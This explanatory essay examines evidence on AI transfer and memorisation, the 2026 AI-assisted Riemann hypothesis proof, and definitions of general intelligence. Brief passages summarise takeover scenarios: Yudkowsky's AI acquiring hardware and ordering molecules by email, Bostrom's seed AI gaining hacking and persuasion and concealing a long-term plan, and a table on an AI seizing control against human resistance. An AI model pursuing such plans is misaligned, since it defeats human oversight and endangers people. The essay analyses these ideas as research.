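People still supplied most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Post-training and safety-monitoring researchers still credited people with every idea they named. Some staff complained that agents lack "research taste",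 the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, though one had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long. These are a few employees' recollections, but they agree with METR's results on judgement.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that such data undermine forecasts of imminent superintelligence. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he looks at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, which he puts at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's older results using general capability scores are 33 and 41 times as long. METR's timings come from capable programmers who were new to the code. A specialist may work up to ten times as fast, but that would still leave a gap of three or four times. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between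 June and October than these forecasts implied.

Measured progress depends heavily on whether the success threshold is 80% or 50%. The task length at each threshold can be estimated roughly from OpenAI's published rates by treating each range of task lengths as its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 170 and 340 minutes. A logistic curve through the two March figures crosses 50% at about 51 minutes, and one through the October figures crosses it at about 133 minutes. The task length at 50% success therefore doubled every five months, somewhat faster than the seven months METR reported in 2025. The same curves cross 80% at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, which is hardly any progress. The 80% estimates lie far outside the range of the data, and changes in delegation affect all four estimates. Still, they suggest that Naam and OpenAI can describe the same agents so differently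 because the agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks but remained unreliable at short ones.

The better threshold to use depends on how easily someone can catch the failures. A researcher who can quickly see that a result is wrong loses little by trying an agent that succeeds half the time. But if a task has ten steps that depend on one another and nobody checks between them, an agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the task only about 11% of the time.

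## Telling transfer from overlap with the training data

A correct answer is evidence of transfer only if the model did not learn that answer in training. This is hard to establish for large language models, because developers train them on much of the public web and rarely publish the text. If the training text contains the test questions or close copies of them, a problem known as contamination, a model can look far more capable than it is. Researchers deal with this by searching the training text, altering known questions, writing new ones, or training small models on data they control. Many of their results suggest that models depend heavily on what they saw in training. The strongest evidence against this comes from the open mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026, because nobody had written solutions that the systems could copy.

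### Three explanations for one correct answer

Suppose a model gets this problem right: "A baker fills 12 trays with 15 rolls each and sells 130 rolls. How many are left?" The answer is 12 × 15 − 130 = 50.

The model may have memorised the answer because the problem was in its training text. It may have learned a template from thousands of similar problems, multiplying the first two numbers and subtracting the third. Or it may have worked out what happens to the rolls, combining operations it knows in a way that no training example did.

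Changing the problem helps to tell these apart. If the baker fills 14 trays, the answer becomes 80, but a model that memorised the original will probably still answer 50. If she instead fills 12 trays, packs the rolls in bags of eight and sells every full bag, the 180 rolls fill 22 bags and four are left over. A model following the original template would subtract 8 from 180 and answer 172.

| Explanation | Original problem | 14 trays | Bags of eight |
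|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Familiar template | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Known parts in a new combination | Right | Right | Right |

Real results are harder to interpret. A model can fail the version with bags because of an arithmetic slip, or pass it because the training text also had problems about full bags. Researchers can conclude from a pass that the model made a new combination only if they know that the combination was missing from the training data.

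### Searching for copies

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. A program cuts each question into overlapping runs of words and looks for the same runs in the training data. Brown and colleagues did this for GPT-3 with runs of 13 words. They had meant to remove the matches before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They therefore compared GPT-3's scores on the questions without matches with its scores on the full tests, and found little difference on most tests.

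A search for exact runs of words misses paraphrases and translations. "A gardener plants 12 rows of 15 bulbs and digs up 130" has the same solution as the baker's problem but shares no long run with it. The search can also flag harmless matches. For example, a reading test may quote a news article that appears in the training text without the test's questions.

Outsiders who cannot search the training text can test whether the model has memorized the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, and the model reproduced the rest word for word in more than half the cases. It could not do this with questions published after its release. The same model had improved on MATH-500 after training with random rewards, so at least some of that improvement probably came from memorized questions.

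### Altered problems and changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks, for example by asking language models to add in base nine or to write programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. If the numbers in the baker's problem are in base nine, 12 × 15 is 181 and the answer is 51. A model that understands how number bases work can adapt, while one that has only practised ordinary arithmetic will answer 50.

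GPT-4 and the other models usually did better than chance under the changed rules but much worse than under the usual ones. This shows that their skill depended partly on practice with the usual rules. They may still have had some general skill, since most people would also make more mistakes in base nine.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 school word problems from a test called GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Accuracy generally fell when the numbers changed, though the best models lost very little. A model that had only memorised answers would have failed nearly every version, so these results count against pure memorisation.

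The models' accuracy fell by up to 65% when the researchers added an irrelevant remark to the problems. In the baker's problem, the remark might be that ten of the rolls were smaller than average. Models often subtracted such numbers, as if they had to use every number in a word problem. Even o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, lost 17.5 percentage points of accuracy.

Later tests of early reasoning models gave similar results. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) changed hard mathematics problems so that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost about 13. The models sometimes applied the old method anyway. But the changed problems were also harder, which explains part of the loss.

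Reasoning models have done far better on new questions since then. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 '100년 난제' 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), Google's Gemini Deep Think fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The organisers choose new problems every year, so the model is very unlikely to have memorised the solutions. But olympiad problems draw on well-known techniques, which a model can learn from decades of earlier contests. Testing a model on questions written after its training ended therefore does much more to rule out memorised answers than the reuse of familiar templates.

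### How often a concept must appear

A test question can be new even if everything in it is common in the training data. Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied how the frequency of a concept affects models such as CLIP. CLIP can identify a heron without labelled examples, but its pretraining data may include thousands of captioned images of herons.

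Udandarao and colleagues estimated how often each concept appeared in four collections of captioned pictures, the largest with about 400 million. They then compared these counts with accuracy on 17 classification tests, which covered birds, aircraft, food and textures among other things. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* · log₁₀(number of pictures)

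Suppose a model recognises a bird species 40% of the time after training on 100 pictures of it, and each tenfold increase in pictures adds 10 percentage points. It would need 1,000 pictures to reach 50%, 10,000 to reach 60% and 100,000 to reach 70%. Rare species may never have that many pictures online, so collecting more of the web is an inefficient way to learn about them.

Developers have since found that choosing the training data helps, as it did when DINOv3 learned to identify species. This improves coverage by including more relevant examples, which is different from making the model better at things the data lacks.

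### Chains of reasoning outside the training data

Researchers can know exactly what a model has seen if they train it from scratch on artificial data. Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

Zhao and colleagues' system, DataAlchemy, generates puzzles about strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so LEMON becomes YRZBA. Another moves every letter one place along and brings the last to the front, so YRZBA becomes AYRZB. The researchers trained models on examples that showed these steps in full, then tested them on combinations of operations missing from the training data, on strings of different lengths, on different numbers of steps, and on prompts in a different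 format.

The models were almost perfect on the kinds of puzzle they had trained on, but almost never solved the new combinations. They also did badly when the length or format changed. They still wrote plausible steps, which is why Zhao and colleagues call the reasoning a mirage. A little fine-tuning on a new kind of puzzle fixed the failures. This suggests the models had learned particular patterns of steps and could easily learn another, but had not learned to combine operations in general.

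The DataAlchemy experiment clearly shows that a model can write out reasoning without being able to extend it. It is weaker evidence about current reasoning models, which are far larger and have learned much more. Current models are also trained with reinforcement learning, and Yuan and colleagues' model learned to chain operations on letters that way after imitation had failed. So the failures in DataAlchemy may come partly from how its models were trained.

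### Orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict well without learning why its predictions are right. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Later that century, Isaac Newton explained them with a force that also governs falling objects and the tides:

*F* = *G* · *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will be next month. Newton's law also covers situations that the ellipses do not, such as a spacecraft firing its engine on the way to the Moon.

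In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer about the size of GPT-2 on up to 20 billion tokens to predict the next positions of planets in simulated solar systems. The model predicted them very accurately, and the researchers asked whether it had learned anything like Newton's law to do so.

Vafa and colleagues developed a test called an inductive bias probe. They give a trained model a small amount of data about a related task, in this case predicting the force on a planet, and examine how the model extrapolates from it. A model that already represented orbits in terms of forces should need only a few examples to predict the rest correctly, for instance that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

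The transformer did not extrapolate in this way. When Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its force predictions, the resulting law made no physical sense. In other experiments, models that did better on such probes also did better when fine-tuned on new tasks that depend on the same underlying structure. The orbit model's accurate predictions were therefore a poor guide to what else it could learn.

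The result weakens the argument that a good enough predictor must discover how the world works, because a model can predict well using shortcuts that apply only to its training data. But the result comes from one small model trained only on orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the reason for the failure was unclear, and argues that inductive biases, the kinds of explanation a model's design favours, guide what the model learns about the world. If so, a model with a different design might learn something closer to Newton's law from the same data.

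### Discoveries in another field

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether practice at making discoveries in one science helps in another. It started from the Good–Turing estimate of how much a set of data leaves out. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. In training data, statements that appear only once, called monofacts, correspond to the species seen once.

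A model that says only what it has seen cannot discover anything, so it has to give some probability to unseen statements. Most of these are false, but some are plausible enough to be worth testing. Uzunoglu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected share of a model's output that consists of discoveries is at most

β · (μ + calibration error + sampling error)

where μ is the share of training examples that are monofacts and β is the highest chance that any plausible unseen candidate is true. If μ is 0.3, β is 0.5 and the errors are negligible, at most 15% of the output can be discoveries. The model will also make false claims. If one in five of its plausible candidates is true, it will produce four false ones for every discovery.

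Researchers fine-tuned two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, on two tasks. In materials science, the model received chemical elements, some desired properties and a description of a crystal's structure, and had to give the exact formula. The test formulas first appeared in a public database after the cutoff for the models' pretraining data. In genetics, the model had to find the single change to a DNA sequence that would produce a given level of activity in three cell types.

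Both models recovered more of the unseen answers in both fields as the share of monofacts in the fine-tuning data rose from zero to 100%. For materials, a monofact was a combination of elements that occurred in only one training example. More reasoning time raised the success rates but did not remove the effect. The effect also persisted when the number of different combinations was held constant, so variety alone does not explain it. Repeating the training data three or five times weakened the effect.

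A further experiment tested transfer between materials and DNA with gpt-oss-20b. Models trained on both generally found more materials when the DNA data contained more monofacts, although the trend was uneven. When the DNA data contained the most monofacts, these models did slightly better than a model trained only on materials. Models trained only on DNA were much worse at finding materials, and the share of monofacts made no difference.

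This suggests that practice at discovery in one field can help in another only if the model also trains in the second field. The evidence for this limited transfer is uncertain, because the mixed training used twice as many examples as the materials training it was compared with. The models trained only on DNA may also have failed because the format of the materials task was unfamiliar. The test accepts only the recorded formula, although other materials might have met the same requirements. Still, practising discovery in genetics was not enough to make gpt-oss-20b good at finding materials, whatever chemistry it had learned in pretraining.

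### Open mathematical problems

In 2026, models solved many problems that nobody had solved before, although the experiments so far suggest that they should struggle with such problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* starts its account in May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. In October, it released 706 significant results at once.

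On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It states where the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, can equal zero. Mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis, but nobody had proved it. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that another of these would be solved by the end of the year.

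Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from basic logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

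The checking has been unusually thorough. The Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's mathematics library) declared full confidence in the proof in a joint statement on 21 November, reprinted in ITHome's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several separately written programs had accepted the proof. Two tools also confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib. This matters because Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

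ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes further checks recorded by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. The main theorems depend only on three standard axioms, and a rebuild on an isolated computer exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file. On 25 November, Anthropic researchers published a shorter version of about 76,000 lines. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo each checked the proof again and found no errors. The shorter version also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

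By December 2026, there was very little doubt that the proof was correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. Its president told the BBC that the rules date from before AI, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* The computer checks cover the proof but not how Alpöge and Claude found it, which is known mostly from Alpöge's own account. They also don't cover the hundreds of other results from 2026, each of which needs its own check.

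### New ideas or new combinations?

A correct proof of an open problem rules out the simplest explanation, that the model memorised the answer, but it is harder to tell how much of the proof is new. In the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the result, says that mathematicians know the proof is correct but do not know what the proof is.

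The proof's length is a poor guide. Alpöge admitted that much of the code was unnecessary and that he was joking when he claimed a written version would have more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real figure at 60,000. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds the tools for it, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

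In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he set out to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, one of which was already new. The argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov used to settle a related problem about function fields. Stepanov's method depends on counting some points several times, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating it with a very long chain of theta lifts, a known way of turning one kind of function into another. In terms of the baker's problem, this looks like a new combination of known parts, though one that is extremely hard to find.

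Mathematicians who have looked at the proof are cautious. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but at first glance he thought the new proof used "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard says it is too early to know how much of the new proof is new theory and how much uses existing techniques. Rubinstein has published a 265-page explanation, but it is incomplete. The joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities mentions the proof's new ideas but does not describe them.

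Some transfer within mathematics is already fairly clear. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes one case. The Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem with techniques from a different part of algebraic geometry, though peer review was still pending at the time. Using a method where specialists had not thought to try it goes well beyond filling in a template, even if every step of the method was in the training data.

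### A heavily trained field

Mathematics is also one of the fields developers train their models on most. Dong-A Ilbo reports that Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train AlphaProof, a specialised system, on about 80 million mathematical statements. While working on a hard problem, AlphaProof also generates millions of similar problems and trains on them. Claude's training may be quite different, but developers generally train reasoning models on a lot of mathematics because software can check the answers.

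If a program can recognise a valid proof, a long search is also worthwhile, even with thousands of failures for each success. ENTER.CO says that OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes reportedly cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems in parallel. The published results are mostly successes, so they do not show how often the models fail or how much of the work depended on a mathematician choosing a promising approach, as Alpöge did.

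The solved problems are therefore strong evidence that training can produce abilities beyond anything in the training data, at least in a field with plenty of data and reliable checks. They are much weaker evidence that those abilities carry over to fields that lack such data and checks. To measure this transfer, researchers would need to compare a model's performance on non-mathematical work with and without the extra mathematical training. The smaller experiments that have made this comparison found that the gains were lower in fields less like mathematics.

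Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the proof is important because of the method behind it. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, he argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI. This would not require transfer from mathematics. A developer could build automatic checks for chip design and train a model on chip problems, and the model would get better at designing chips without any help from number theory. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky could still be right about the method in that case, because no program can check a wedding plan the way Lean checks a proof.

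## What futurist arguments and formal definitions mean by general intelligence

People who predict an intelligence explosion usually start from a machine with general intelligence, but they mean different things by the term. Some describe a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task, while others assume only that it is good at designing AI. Researchers who want to measure progress have added their own definitions, from a mathematical formula to tests adapted from human psychology, and a system can meet one of these definitions but fail another.

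### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the best-known version of the argument. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

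The definition is much broader than the argument requires. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could start the same process, even if it could not diagnose measles. Good had earlier set this narrower condition in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), where the machine only has to be "good enough" to work on designing an even better one.

Good also proposed a way to get there that depends on learning. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the cost, and then, for a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence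 might reach a limit, in which case computers would still search for information, translate languages and write mostly uninspired poetry.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. This follows only if its successors are good at everything. If the first machine can only design AI, the argument supports a narrower conclusion, that it would produce machines that are better at designing AI. Those machines could cure diseases only if their skill transferred to medicine or they trained other systems for it.

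### From better AI to superintelligence

In an October 2008 post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, Yudkowsky defines intelligence as the ability to steer events towards a goal in many domains while using few resources. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person who has watched both could build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do nothing outside chess. Evolution has produced solutions in many domains, but so wastefully that Yudkowsky rates its intelligence very low.

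His later analysis of the explosion depends on something narrower. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much each improvement in an AI helps it to find the next. He illustrates this with a nuclear chain reaction, in which the number *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Suppose an AI improves itself by 10%, and each improvement leads to another that is *k* times as large. If we simply add the improvements up, the total is

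10% × (1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …)

If *k* is 0.5, the total never exceeds 20%. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, and above 1 each step is larger than the last.

Yudkowsky sets out arguments for different values of *k*. It could be below one because many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal gain in performance. It could be just above one because the world economy, in which people reinvest in new technology, has grown roughly exponentially. Or it could be far above one because an AI could reinvest its discoveries in a larger or faster brain, which people have never been able to do. These arguments are indirect, and nobody had measured *k*. Yudkowsky presents the growth of self-improving AI as an open problem.

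In this analysis, *k* measures only how well AI improves AI, and the improvement may come from a population of systems. Breadth matters for what Yudkowsky thinks might follow. In his most dramatic scenario, an AI acquires more hardware, works out how to predict protein structures, orders custom molecules from laboratories by email and uses them to build tiny factories. This requires skill in several fields and the ability to carry out a long plan. But not every step requires a general system. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program, has since become very good at predicting protein structures.

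Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. But his account of how one might arise begins with a less capable system, a "seed AI" that becomes better at AI design than its programmers. He argues that a system able to amplify its own intelligence could then acquire the other abilities it lacks, such as strategy, hacking and persuasion. To take control of the world in his scenario, the system would also need to form and conceal a long-term plan.

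Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) similarly describe an explosion that begins with human-level AI and leads to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. In a passage that Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*, they put the turning point at "a better-than-human capacity for AI design". Evidence about transfer is mainly relevant to the next step, from being good at AI design to being good at everything else. An excellent AI designer could find better training methods, but some of the data needed in fields such as biology comes only from slow experiments.

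### Drexler's alternative

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether general capability has to belong to a single machine. He observed that studies of superintelligence usually assume something like a mind that pursues goals. He started instead from how developers produce AI systems and what tasks those systems perform.

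*The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler's slides for a January 2019 workshop, sets out the argument in steps. AI systems come out of research and development, which consists of tasks that AI can automate. Automating AI research speeds up the development of further systems, and eventually AI services cover every task that people want done. Drexler writes that "automated service development is general intelligence". One service might translate contracts and another design circuits. Neither has to be good at the other's work, because the development process can produce a new service whenever someone needs one.

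In this model, improvement is recursive, but no machine rewrites itself. Drexler explains in the EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) that agents can exist in it, but they are products for particular purposes and do not drive progress. One objection is that a company may prefer a system it can tell to make money and then leave alone, even if separate services could do the same work under supervision.

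In the retrospective *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler writes that his abstract model fits quite well, although the technology developed very differently than he expected. He is right that AI increasingly contributes to its own development through many separate tasks. But developers now sell agents as a main product, and the services are much less specialised underneath than his account suggests, since a single pretrained language model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions.

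### Five requirements

Futurist arguments about general intelligence mix at least five abilities. The first is breadth, or competence at many tasks. The second is learning to do tasks the system was not trained for. The third is retention, or keeping what it learns after the task ends. The fourth is pursuing a goal through a long plan whose steps depend on one another. The fifth is doing research that improves AI itself.

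| Prediction | Breadth | Learning new tasks | Retention | Long plans | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Within AI research | Within AI research | Successors can store the gains | Useful, but people or many systems can divide the work | Essential |
| One system outperforms people in nearly every field | Essential | Essential where training data is lacking | Essential for jobs learned over months | Essential for long projects | Only a possible route |
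| An AI takes control against human resistance | In strategy, persuasion, hacking and similar fields | Essential when people respond in new ways | Essential during the attempt | Essential | Only a possible route |
| Drexler's comprehensive services | Across the whole collection | In the development process | In new versions of the services | Optional | Essential |

An intelligence explosion requires the least breadth of these. A model could contribute to one by improving the code for training its successor, even if it forgets every conversation and does not outperform people at law, plumbing or writing novels.

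AI research requires several skills, including programming, running experiments, choosing which ideas to pursue and obtaining computing power. Progress on these has been uneven, as OpenAI's figures on its own agents show. If AI does 80% of the work 20 times as fast and people take as long as before on the remaining 20%, the total time falls to 24% of the original (4% + 20%), so research goes about four times as fast. Making the automated part infinitely fast would raise this only to five times. A weakness in one part of AI research can therefore hold back an intelligence explosion, and judging ideas is one of the parts to which skill at easily checked work seems to transfer least.

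### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a simulated factory. Their measure is

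Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

where π is the agent and *V* is the total reward it can expect in the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves its weight.

Suppose there are only two environments, and two agents with these results:

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward |
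|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The specialist scores 1/8 × 1.0 = 0.125. The all-rounder scores 1/8 × 0.7 + 1/32 × 0.9 = 0.116, so the specialist ranks higher even though it fails completely in B. Program lengths also depend on the programming language. If both programs took four bits in another language, the specialist would score 0.063 and the all-rounder 0.100. For any two languages, the lengths can differ only up to a fixed limit, but the difference can be enough to change which agent counts as more intelligent.

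Nobody can compute the measure exactly. Finding *K* requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of these run for a very long time, and Turing proved that no procedure can always tell whether a program will ever stop. The sum also covers infinitely many environments. A computer can keep improving its estimate, but nobody can tell how close the estimate is. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) say that this makes a practical test hard to build, and they approximate the measure by testing agents on a sample of environments.

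The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle that one should favour the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects weighting those environments by simplicity. Simplicity is a poor guide to how much an environment matters, although it may help predict which environment an agent is in. For example, noughts and crosses would get more weight than a hospital because a much shorter program can describe it, even though decisions in a hospital matter more.

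Unlike Yudkowsky's definition, the measure also does not account for how much computation an agent uses. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets the highest score, though no real computer could run it. Under this formula, an agent can be general without being equally good at everything. It earns a high score by learning quickly in many environments, and it loses little by failing in very complicated ones.

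### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics think mathematics rules out general intelligence. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search and optimisation in 1997, after Wolpert had proved similar results for learning. For learning, the result is that if every possible relation between inputs and outputs is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on unseen cases.

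Suppose a light is either on or off at each of three moments, and all eight possible sequences are equally likely. After a learner has seen "on, on", two sequences remain, one ending in "on" and the other in "off". Any prediction therefore has a one-in-two chance of being right, so a learner that expects patterns to continue does no better than one that expects them to break.

The theorem is correct, but it assumes a world without regularities. A compression program can shorten fewer than one in a thousand of all possible million-bit sequences by more than ten bits. Yet ordinary compression programs shorten English text by more than half. Text, photographs and physical measurements belong to a tiny, highly regular subset of possible data, and a method that exploits their common regularities can do well across that subset.

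The theorem rules out a learner that beats every other in all possible worlds, but Good's machine only has to surpass people in the world where they both operate. The theorem also does not show how far learning carries over between real fields, such as mathematics and medicine. Both fields contain regularities, and only experiments can show how many of them a given system can use in both.

### Levels of AGI

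Most practical definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) compare systems with people. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed several levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. The levels are based on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares the scheme to the levels used for self-driving cars.

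| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – |
| 1: Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues' levels can describe a system's performance in one narrow field or across most tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an example of a narrow virtuoso. On Morris and colleagues' account, the language models of around 2024 were only emerging AGI. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues judge systems by what they can do, not by their internal processes or whether anyone has deployed them. They also expect general systems to learn new skills,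 but their levels do not require a system to improve AI.

The phrase "most tasks" is vague. If a test has ten tasks and "most" means at least six, a system that reaches the 99th percentile on six tasks and fails the other four would be rated a virtuoso, while one at the 60th percentile on all ten would be rated only competent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that this scheme classes a system as either narrow or general, and propose five levels of generality instead. Their levels record breadth better, but someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how finely to divide them. Today's systems would score much higher on a list with many mathematics and programming tasks than on one full of practical jobs.

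### A definition based on human abilities

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to the levels, lists the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already taken a similar approach. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". Its test adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from correlations between people's results on many mental tests. Ten abilities each contribute up to ten percentage points to an AI's score.

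| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

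GPT-5's scores in individual areas are more informative than its 57% total in "A Definition of AGI". It got full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, which a person must do to learn a job. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the total is not a measure of current AI. As late as November 2026, however, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the scores from "A Definition of AGI".

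A simple average lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory would score 90%, although it could not do many ordinary jobs. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead proposes a measure based on coherence. The choice of measure can greatly change a system's score. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a score of zero.

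*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its list of abilities in advance, so that nobody can drop the ones where a system does badly. But the paper notes that the tests measure coverage of different domains and do not require a system to transfer what it knows to new conditions. The definition also omits autonomous action and does not specify whether a system may rely on people to prompt it. A perfect score would therefore not show that a system could carry out long plans or do AI research. The definition omits physical skills as well, although the psychological theory includes abilities such as touch and coordinated movement.

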